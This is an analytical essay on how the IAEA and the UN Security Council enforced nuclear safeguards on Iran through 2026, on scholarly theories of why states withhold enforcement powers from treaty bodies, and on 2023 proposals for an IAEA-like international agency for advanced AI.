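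Building Natanz in secret was probably legal. The original rule normally required design information only 180 days before a plant was due to receive nuclear material, according to the IAEA's report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). To show a breach, inspectors had to find out whether Iran had already used undeclared material. By November 2003 they knew it had. Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it, used some of it to test centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and separated a little plutonium.

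### Three years to a finding

The IAEA therefore had evidence of breaches 15 months after the exiles' announcement, but the Board waited another 22 months to call them non-compliance. In October 2003 France, Germany and the United Kingdom had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and to apply the Additional Protocol before ratifying it, in return for keeping the case out of the Security Council. The United States wanted a referral. But it had just invaded Iraq over weapons that had not been found, and many Board members were wary of giving it grounds for another war. In November 2003 the Board "strongly deplored" Iran's failures but avoided the word "non-compliance", which would have obliged it to report Iran to the Council.

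The delay brought some cooperation from Iran, which applied the Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006 and suspended most enrichment work during that time. The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted a plant at Isfahan that turns uranium into gas for centrifuges. The three European governments then sided with the United States.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
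|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | IAEA Board finds non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | IAEA Board refers Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 31 July 2006 | Council demands that Iran suspend enrichment | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 23 December 2006 | Council bans trade in nuclear and missile goods | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 March 2007 | Council bans Iranian arms exports | 15 | 0 | 0 |
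| 3 March 2008 | Council adds travel bans and calls for cargo inspections | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 June 2010 | Council bans sales of heavy weapons to Iran and widens limits on banks and shipping | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Russia and China abstained on the finding but voted for the referral, after the other permanent members agreed that the Council would take no action for a month. They then weakened the drafts of each set of sanctions before voting for them. The Council imposed sanctions less than 11 months after the referral, compared with 13 and a half years for North Korea.

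Iran responded to the referral by ceasing to apply the Additional Protocol, and kept enriching uranium. It had a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 and about 19,000 by 2013. The most damaging measures against it came from outside the UN. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports then fell by about half. The Security Council's resolutions gave these measures some legal justification. Serious negotiations followed in 2013.

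### The 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran signed up to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to limit its stock to about 200 kg for 15 years, and to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges. In exchange, the Council, the EU and the United States lifted their nuclear sanctions.

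Inspectors gained access that ordinary safeguards agreements do not provide. Iran again applied the Additional Protocol and agreed to let the IAEA monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mills for 25. A secret enrichment plant would therefore have needed its own secret supply of uranium and machines. The agency put the cost of this extra work at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million.

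The deal also set deadlines for resolving disputes over access to undeclared sites. If the agency asked to visit one, Iran could propose another way to address its concerns. If they had not agreed after 14 days, the dispute went to a commission of the deal's eight parties, which had seven days to decide what Iran must do. Iran then had three days to do it. A decision needed five of the eight votes. The four Western governments and the EU held five, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access even if they voted together.

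Critics thought 24 days would give Iran time to clean up a small laboratory. Iran could remove computers and papers in that time, but uranium is hard to scrub away. In 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at a site in Tehran that Iran had already emptied. The bigger weakness was that the 24 days began only if someone invoked the procedure. In 2020 Iran kept inspectors out of two other sites for about seven months, and the IAEA relied instead on ordinary diplomacy and a Board resolution to get in.

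### How snapback reverses the veto

Lifting sanctions worried the Western governments, because Russia or China could veto any attempt to restore them. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, dealt with this through a procedure known as snapback:

1. A government that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
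3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the notice.
4. If the resolution fails, all the earlier sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

In the fictional case of Marovia, 11 of the 15 members voted for sanctions, but the draft failed because Marovia's ally vetoed it. Under snapback, the Council instead votes on a draft to keep sanctions lifted, which needs nine votes and no veto to pass. If France has complained, it can veto this draft and bring the sanctions back, even if the other 14 members vote yes. Marovia's ally can vote for the draft, but it cannot block the sanctions, because its veto would also defeat the draft.

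Baruch had wanted the permanent members to give up their veto over punishment. Under the Iran deal they kept it, so the Charter did not have to be amended. They agreed in advance that sanctions would return if one of them complained and then vetoed the draft resolution to keep sanctions lifted. A participant without a permanent seat, such as Germany, could also start the procedure, but sanctions would then return only if the draft got fewer than nine votes or a permanent member vetoed it.

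Russia and China could accept snapback because it committed them to so little. It could restore only sanctions that they had already voted for, against a single country, and the power would expire on 18 October 2025. A complaint about any breach would bring back all of those sanctions, and Iran had declared that it would stop keeping the deal if that happened. A government could therefore threaten snapback many times but use it only once.

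### The American withdrawal and the attempt of 2020

The negotiators had designed snapback for a breach by Iran. In May 2018 the United States left the deal instead, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. According to Wasil, the Trump administration thought the deal gave Iran too much in return for too little, and that its inspections were inadequate. The United States reimposed its sanctions, and European companies left Iran to protect their business in the much larger American market.

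Iran had no useful remedy. It could have complained to the Council, but the only penalty under resolution 2231 was sanctions on Iran. It waited a year and then began to exceed the limits in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and that April it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. It argued that it was still a participant because resolution 2231 named it as one and did not provide for removing it. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, because the American government had announced two years earlier that it was ending its participation. The Council's president, Indonesia, declined to act on the notice, and no vote took place. In September the United States declared that the sanctions were back, but hardly anyone applied them. The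 next American administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

Although snapback was meant to work without anyone's agreement, other governments still had to accept that the country giving notice was entitled to do so. Resolution 2231 named no court to settle that question.

### June to September 2025

By June 2025 the IAEA had spent years asking Iran about uranium traces at several undeclared sites. On 12 June its Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to explain them was non-compliance. The Board also found, under a separate clause, that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. It did not refer the case to the Security Council. Iran replied that it would open another enrichment plant.

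Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on three nuclear sites. Inspectors stopped work when the bombing started, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn them all for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the law cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

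France, Germany and the United Kingdom could still trigger snapback, but their right to do so would expire that October. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not meet those terms, and the three countries gave notice on 28 August.

On 19 September a draft to keep the sanctions lifted failed in the Council, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A Russian and Chinese proposal to wait six months failed by the same vote on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the following night. Both drafts fell five votes short of the nine they needed, so they would have failed without any veto. The reversed veto still mattered, because under the ordinary rules Russia and China could have blocked new sanctions even if every other member wanted them.

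Russia and China say the sanctions never returned. They argue that the Europeans broke their own promises after 2018 and did not properly complete the deal's dispute procedure, which the Europeans say they started in 2020. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a statement for the four Western powers, calls the restored resolutions "a clear, legal and operational reality". In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), calls them "terminated".

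The text of resolution 2231 supports the Western position, since the three governments had never left the deal. But snapback could only restore the legal duty to apply sanctions. China buys most of Iran's oil, and a UN sanctions committee works by consensus, so two permanent members that reject the duty can greatly weaken its effect.

### What inspectors could see by November 2026

The agency regained some access in the autumn of 2025. On 9 September its director, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return to all declared sites. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

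On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the war was still going on, with pauses, that autumn. Najafi told the Board that the two sides had signed a memorandum in Islamabad in June and that the United States broke it three weeks later. In mid-November the United States struck a missile site on an Iranian island, and Bahrain's military reported intercepting Iranian aerial attacks, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

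Since the new attacks, inspectors have seen only the Bushehr power station, which they visited in June and September. Before the first strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, almost 50 times the deal's limit. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, of which the agency had verified all but 8 kg. If enriched further, the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten bombs by the agency's yardstick, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report. The agency believes that more than 200 kg survives at one site but cannot confirm it. Early in 2026 satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The agency has also never seen Iran's fourth enrichment plant, which is at Isfahan too, or learned exactly where it is. It cancelled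 its first visit when the bombing began.

Najafi argues that Iran is unable to perform its obligations and has not suspended them. He cites the rules on impossibility and fundamental change of circumstances in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and points out that the agency itself withdrew its inspectors because conditions were unsafe. This is a fair defence for a bombed tunnel while air strikes continue, but a much weaker one for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes did not affect, and for the written report on its uranium that Iran still owes, which requires no visit. Grossi says his inspectors work near the front line in Ukraine and could make similar arrangements in Iran.

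On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The four Western powers acknowledged that the agency's Statute had required the referral after the finding of June 2025, and said the Board had waited more than a year to give Iran another chance. By then, in the Western view, the UN sanctions had already been back for almost a year. Any new sanctions would face a veto. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the referral futile.

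Grossi briefed the Council in October, praising mediation efforts by Oman, Pakistan, Qatar and Egypt, and suggested returning to the Cairo terms. In November he proposed "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Days later, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not see the damaged plants until the war had ended for good and Iran's other conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

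Iran has not left the NPT. Asharq Al-Awsat quotes Grossi confirming its membership in September 2026, and in November the agency was still reporting on the safeguards agreement that depends on that membership. Withdrawal would end the agency's legal claim to enter any of these sites, and would probably give the United States and Israel another reason to attack.

### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty. They met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, two months into the war, and tried to reach consensus on a final document. Many governments wanted it to express concern about the Board's finding against Iran. The first draft mentioned Iran's "non-compliance", according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), but later drafts said only that Iran must never acquire nuclear weapons.

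Iran still found that unacceptable, and also objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats as saying that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided that there was no consensus and never put the text forward.

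The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. But if they set aside every dispute about a particular country, they will hardly address compliance. In any case, a conference that works by consensus cannot easily judge its members, because an accused state can block its own censure.

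The failure changed no one's legal obligations, but it meant the members made no collective statement about Iran's breaches or the bombing of plants under safeguards.

### Did the agency fail, or did governments?

Wasil warns that a major power can walk away from an agreement when its position changes, and the events of 2016 to 2018 support him. Inspectors had good access and Iran kept to the main limits, but the agreement collapsed because of a US decision that the agency could not influence. The agency's earlier record is weaker. It missed almost two decades of undeclared work until exiles and governments pointed to the sites, though it usually got the facts right once it knew where to look.

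A harsher view is that the Board's findings encouraged military attack and led Iran to restrict inspectors' access. Israel attacked one day after the finding of June 2025, but its prime minister said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, so the finding probably helped Israel justify the attack but did not cause it. The claim about access is stronger, because Iran dropped the Additional Protocol after the referral of 2006 and cancelled the Cairo agreement on the day of a Board resolution. Anyone drafting such a system should expect an accused government to retaliate against the inspectors, since they are the part of the system it can reach.

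Even so, a Board that never made findings would give governments little reason to answer inspectors' questions. The strikes also did far more damage to verification than any resolution did. On 12 June 2025 the agency could account for Iran's most dangerous uranium almost to the kilogram, and a few weeks later it did not know where most of it was. The strikes did wreck the enrichment plants, and Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran rebuilding them, but nobody can say how long that gain will last while so much of the uranium is missing.

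Iran complains of selective enforcement. It admitted inspectors for decades, and two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the NPT, bombed the plants those inspectors were checking. The agency's members had declared in earlier resolutions that such attacks violate international law, yet neither attacker faced a UN penalty. The United States also faced no penalty for abandoning the 2015 deal. This does not excuse the undeclared uranium, which predates both the American withdrawal and the strikes, but it does weaken the argument for accepting inspections. Other governments have now seen that admitting inspectors does not protect a country from attack.

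## Why governments agree to wide aims and withhold the means

The bombing of Iran's inspected plants may make other governments warier of inspectors, but governments were withholding powers from international bodies long before that. Lawyers and political scientists have proposed several explanations since the early 1990s. Some explain why these bodies cannot impose penalties and others why they lack access, and an explanation that holds for penalties may not hold for access.

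### Are most breaches deliberate?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments usually intend to keep their treaties. They treat this as a working assumption and admit that nobody can prove it, because there is no sensible way to weigh Iraq's respect for the Turkish, Jordanian and Saudi borders against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Officials save effort by following a rule instead of recalculating their interests each time, and they feel some obligation to obey the law. A government that has spent years negotiating a treaty has also usually secured terms it can accept.

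When states do break a treaty, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time it takes to change an economy. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their CFC consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help, so punishing them would not have worked. Chayes and Chayes think sanctions are costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect.

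They also argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, just as a speed limit can work even if most drivers go slightly over it. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the nearest border, although its 1972 treaty with the United States on missile defences allowed such radars only at the edge of the country. The United States complained for years but kept the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research group, is more critical of such patience, however, and argues that Washington avoids acting on opponents' breaches to protect the negotiating process, which can damage American security.

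Chayes and Chayes explain several cases well. Russia lacked the money to close its CFC factories on time, Mexico's aviation authority needed technical help, and the United States and Russia needed longer than the treaty allowed to destroy their chemical weapons. But the Soviet Union, Iraq, North Korea and Assad's Syria all hid weapons programmes. Chayes and Chayes accept that such deliberate breaches happen but consider them infrequent. Their article, published in the spring of 1993, mentions North Korea as a country that had accepted inspectors under pressure, but in March of that year North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

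Deliberate cheating by states may be rare, but one hidden weapons programme can do more harm than a hundred late reports. A body that controls a dangerous technology therefore has to be designed for governments that cheat deliberately.

### Easy treaties and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agree that most states comply with most treaties but doubt that this makes punishment unnecessary. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they may avoid the ones they would be tempted to break. To illustrate this, they imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by three-quarters. She hears similarly few mistakes at concerts there and in a rival district that has kept its funding. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras in her district may have switched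 to easier music.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. (Rabitz uses the same word for how precise, binding and well supported the rules are.) The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze both sides' land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing number. The second would have let their total nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Because these agreements demanded so little restraint, they did not need much enforcement. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that polluters were already prepared to make the first cuts required by the Montreal Protocol.

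A model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent illustrates the argument. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if each country knows that the other would retaliate against cheating for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even if retaliation lasts forever, the two countries can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

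The history of trade rules fits this pattern. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty after the Second World War, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used authorized sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, adopts rulings and authorizes retaliation unless all members agree not to. Snapback in the Iran deal similarly requires agreement to stop a penalty. Downs and colleagues believe governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of the 1990s without the WTO rule.

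Downs and colleagues have more trouble explaining the missile treaties of the late Cold War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts with no formal penalties for cheating. They concede that there is no easy answer, but suggest that the cuts look deep only by comparison with a Soviet system about to disappear. Dai, another political scientist, points to their finding that the expectation of punishment helped some American-Soviet treaties even without formal provisions. Each superpower could respond to cheating by building more missiles, a threat that most neighbours of the fictional state of Marovia could not make.

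The rules on oil tankers suggest that inspection and punishment work best together. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers often discharged many times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily check. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and almost every owner complied. Simmons, in a review of research on compliance, notes that scholars who emphasize shared norms hardly rule out coercion.

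Downs and colleagues also explain weak penalties directly. In trade, political leaders expect that a domestic industry will one day demand protection and that they will want to give in. They therefore agree on penalties severe enough to prevent constant cheating but mild enough to let them cheat when they badly need to. American leaders reasoned similarly when they insisted on a veto in the UN Charter. They wanted to be able to refuse a war that the Council had approved.

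A smaller group can sometimes grant stronger enforcement powers by leaving out states that would often want to break the rules. Euratom began with only six members and could punish companies directly. But leaving out the states most likely to cheat defeats much of the purpose of a weapons treaty.

### How delay makes cheating pay

Downs and colleagues vary how long a punishment lasts. With Iran and North Korea, the more obvious problem was how long the punishment took to begin. The numbers in the following example are invented to show the effect of delay.

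Suppose keeping a treaty is worth 2 a year to Marovia. Cheating is worth 5 a year until other states punish it, and 0 every year after that. Marovia values each year at 0.9 of the year before. Keeping the treaty forever is worth 2 + (2 × 0.9) + (2 × 0.9²) + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20. If other states take L years to punish cheating, it is worth 50 × (1 − 0.9^L).

| Years before punishment | Total if cheating is worth 5 a year | Total if cheating is worth 8 a year |
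|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 13.6 | **21.7** |
| 4 | 17.2 | **27.5** |
| 5 | **20.5** | **32.8** |

Marovia would do better by cheating in the cases where the total is in bold, because those totals are higher than 20. If cheating is worth 5 a year, Marovia is still deterred when other states take four years to act, but not when they take five. If the technology is more valuable and cheating is worth 8 a year, other states have to act before the third year is over to deter it.

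A harsher penalty can make up for some delay. If Marovia gains 5 a year by cheating and punishment starts after five years, a net loss of about 0.1 a year is enough to deter it. If punishment starts after 13 years, roughly the time between North Korea's first referral and its first UN sanctions, the net loss has to be about 7 a year. That is more than Marovia's yearly gain from cheating, and by then it may have a weapon that makes other governments afraid to impose such a penalty.

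The certainty of punishment also matters. Suppose punishment comes after two years, but there is a three-in-ten chance that a veto will prevent it. Cheating is then worth about 21.7 on average, which is again more than the 20 from keeping the treaty. A ruler who fears losing power may also care less about the future. If Marovia values each year at only 0.8 of the year before, keeping the treaty is worth 10, while cheating at 5 a year for three years is worth 12.2.

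Real governments do not know these values, and many would keep a treaty even if they could gain by cheating. The delay in the example starts at the first breach, so it includes both the time to discover the cheating and the time to respond. Better inspection can shorten only the time to discovery. Iran imported uranium in 1991 without declaring it, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions 15 years later, more than four years after Iran's secret plants became public knowledge.

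### When inspectors see too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races cost both sides so much, because inspectors checking compliance would also see things that could help an enemy. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could show that it was complying by letting inspectors go anywhere.

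In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other monitors it. A deal can hold only if the first state has enough to lose from being caught, given how likely that is. In each period, the chance that cheating is discovered is λ + τ(1 − λ), where λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds and so becomes known to everyone, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. If λ is 0.1, raising τ from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the chance of discovery from 37 to 82 per cent.

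The temptation to cheat therefore sets a minimum for τ. But the watching state may also learn from closer monitoring which bases are weak or how a ruler protects himself. At some point that state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is 0.7 and the maximum is 0.5, no level of inspection will work, even though both states would be better off with a deal. If inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal in this model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

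British records from the early 1930s show this worry. Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that France, if it found out, might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could watch without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that any large breach would have been easy to spot. Downs and colleagues, however, cite research finding that Japan broke the naval rules systematically and that the United States missed most of the violations. Outside monitoring was therefore enough to get a treaty signed but did not make states keep to all of it.

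Better-designed inspections can make governments willing to accept more monitoring. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites at any time and in any place, but American officials later realized that they could not accept this themselves. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two countries agreed to narrower access. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019, as HCSS (2024), a Dutch research centre, notes.

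Coe and Vaynman's argument also helps explain the American complaint in 2001 that biological inspections would be both too weak and too intrusive. Both can be true if detecting cheating requires more inspection than a state can safely accept. A similar problem arose in 1946, when the proposed controls would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs.

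Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq goes too far. Saddam Hussein's Special Security Office both hid weapons work and protected him personally, so inspectors looking for weapons could also learn how he was guarded. Inspections of his palaces carried the same risk. The United States was meanwhile trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and it reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. But Iraq also had weapons programmes to hide for several years after 1991, and the United States invaded in 2003 even though inspectors had spent months there and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

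An international inspectorate could in principle solve the problem by telling other governments only whether a state is complying, but Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it. UNSCOM lost that trust after the 1999 reports of spying.

This trade-off explains why international bodies lack rights of entry better than it explains why they lack penalties. In the model, the watching state alone decides how to respond when it detects cheating, whereas in an international body several governments have to agree first. Inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium in North Korea within a year, but the Security Council imposed no penalty. The model also assumes that both sides would accept a deal on the right terms, which Stalin probably would not have done in 1946. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to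 a deal in principle before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it.

### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) extends the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. It classifies 24 types of military technology by two traits. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology that is hard to distinguish, and they are more likely to see unrelated secrets when they inspect one that is highly integrated.

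| | Narrow use in the armed forces and economy | Use throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: the fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or limited visits |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states need close inspection but can usually tolerate it | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: states have reached almost no agreements |

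The nuclear entry fits the history of the IAEA. Enrichment plants need close inspection, but most countries have few of them, and inspecting them reveals little about the rest of the army or the economy.

Chemical weapons are a harder test. Nearly every industrial economy has chemical plants, and some of their ordinary products can also serve as weapons. Both facts should have made an inspection treaty difficult, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the strongest rights of entry of any treaty. Its drafters reduced the danger of exposing secrets by listing the chemicals that matter and letting the host cover unrelated equipment and papers. Most governments had also lost interest in using these weapons. Vaynman and Volpe allow for such cases, since they claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder when other conditions are equal.

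### Acting early or late

Timing may explain part of the difficulty. Rabitz considers collective-action problems, in which states miss a shared benefit because each acts for itself, pervasive in international cooperation. A new technology can create such a problem, because each government may hope to go ahead while others hold back. If governments wait, they may instead face companies and agencies that have already invested in the technology and will defend it.

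Both problems appear in the history of nuclear control. In 1946 almost no civilian nuclear industry existed to object to an international owner, but neither superpower would give up its chance of having the bomb. By the mid-1950s governments wanted reactors and suppliers wanted to sell them, so an agency that owned the world's nuclear plants was even less likely. The ozone treaty also came late, when CFCs were already in refrigerators and spray cans around the world, but it still succeeded. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, so they had little to lose.

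Political uncertainty may also make rivals more willing to reach agreements. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. It argues that rivals are more likely to accept intrusive monitoring when domestic change makes each less sure of the other's intentions. A government that is certain its rival will cheat sees no point in a deal, but one that has some doubt may take the risk if inspectors can warn it of cheating. The missile treaty of 1987 fits this account, since American officials were still arguing over whether Mikhail Gorbachev's government meant to cooperate. This argument may also help explain why governments agreed on chemical weapons inspections in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had resisted them for decades.

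### Rules that powerful states can escape

A simpler and older explanation is that great powers write rules for others and leave themselves a way out. Vaynman describes a school of thought in which institutions merely reflect what powerful states already want. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) makes the more limited finding that governments negotiate to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or make war less likely, often pursuing more than one of these aims in the same treaty.

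Much of the record supports this explanation. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions against themselves and their allies, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the same five keep nuclear weapons without requiring them to admit inspectors. The United States abandoned the Iran deal without facing a UN penalty. It also blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which had too few judges to hear new cases from December 2019. A government that lost a dispute could then stall the ruling by appealing, which weakened trade rules the United States had helped to write.

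But great powers do not always escape international enforcement. All five permanent members of the Security Council accept chemical weapons inspectors, the parties to the ozone treaty overrode Russia's objection to trade limits, and OPCW members voted Russia off the Executive Council. Great powers have also asked for strong enforcement. Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishment for atomic violations at a time when the United States could count on a majority in the UN, and the permanent members gave inspectors sweeping powers in Iraq after its defeat.

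Smaller states have resisted strong bodies too. India opposed parts of the IAEA's safeguards in the 1950s, and Brazil still objects to making the Additional Protocol a standard requirement. In 2026 Iran rejected a conference text that mentioned its nuclear obligations. Governments of all sizes seem willing to support powers they expect to use against others, but not those that others might use against them. Great powers differ mainly in that they get their way more often.

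### What a weak body can still provide

Governments may have separate reasons for agreeing to wide aims. Chayes and Chayes suggest that when important states doubt that others would obey a strict rule, negotiators may settle for a looser, more general one. Some governments also sign to please an audience at home or abroad, with little intention of doing what they promise, which Chayes and Chayes say happens with human rights treaties. A promise to eliminate a weapon someday is similarly popular, and a government has to do little about it until someone asks to inspect its weapons plant.

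Chayes and Chayes nevertheless defend loose agreements as a starting point. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised only to cooperate on ozone research and policy as far as their means allowed. Two years later they agreed in Montreal to halve CFC consumption, and in 1990 to end it by 2000. The 1975 Helsinki agreement between the Cold War blocs was not legally binding, but Chayes and Chayes credit human rights texts of this kind with helping to inspire the 1980s revolutions in Eastern Europe.

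A norm can also change how other states respond to the same act. If the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence with no treaty in place, the United States would probably have built something to match it. Chayes and Chayes expect that a Soviet system built in breach of the 1972 treaty would have damaged every part of the relationship between the two countries. Rabitz adds that international bodies can set standards, help governments learn from each other, and tell investors which technologies have a future. They can also encourage states to share information they might otherwise withhold.

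Shared facts have mattered in several of these cases. The OPCW's long record of gaps in Assad's declaration helped guide the next Syrian government's search for the missing weapons. The IAEA's measurements gave governments that disagreed about almost everything else a common figure for how much uranium Iran had. Governments that want to act need such facts to persuade others, though the facts do not compel anyone to act.

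The case for weak bodies depends partly on whether they grow stronger. The ozone treaty became much stricter within three years. Ozone was an easier problem, and the treaty lets its parties speed up agreed cuts without waiting for every government to ratify them. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after half a century, and any single member of the group now discussing how to verify the ban can block its report.

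## 2023–2026: proposals for an international AI agency

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future AI systems far more capable than people. They proposed an international authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and limit how widely companies could deploy a system.

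The IAEA has never had a power like the last of these. The three executives did not say what would happen to a government that refused to admit inspectors. They wanted companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily first, and individual countries to follow. They thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

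Three weeks later, on 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a press conference that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). The Australian broadcaster SBS quotes his caveat that "only member states can create it". In July he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN body, and he named three models, according to the UN's text of the speech: the IAEA, the aviation agency ICAO and the UN's panel of climate scientists. The IAEA sends inspectors, ICAO sets standards and audits governments, and the climate panel only assesses research, so a government could support a body like these without agreeing to any inspection. The AI bodies governments have created since then are closest to the climate panel.

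Researchers soon worked out more detailed designs.

### Four institutions, one of them a regulator

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided the work among four possible bodies:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, where experts would assess the risks and benefits of the most capable general-purpose models;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance;
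- a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would develop or buy advanced AI for countries that would otherwise go without;
- an AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to models.

Of the bodies Ho and colleagues describe, only the Governance Organization would regulate. Its monitoring could range in intrusiveness from collecting governments' reports on themselves, through reviewing each country's regulator (as ICAO does), to inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues do not settle who would declare a breach. They leave the penalties to states, which could refuse to import AI from countries that the organization had not certified, or make access to computing power conditional on joining.

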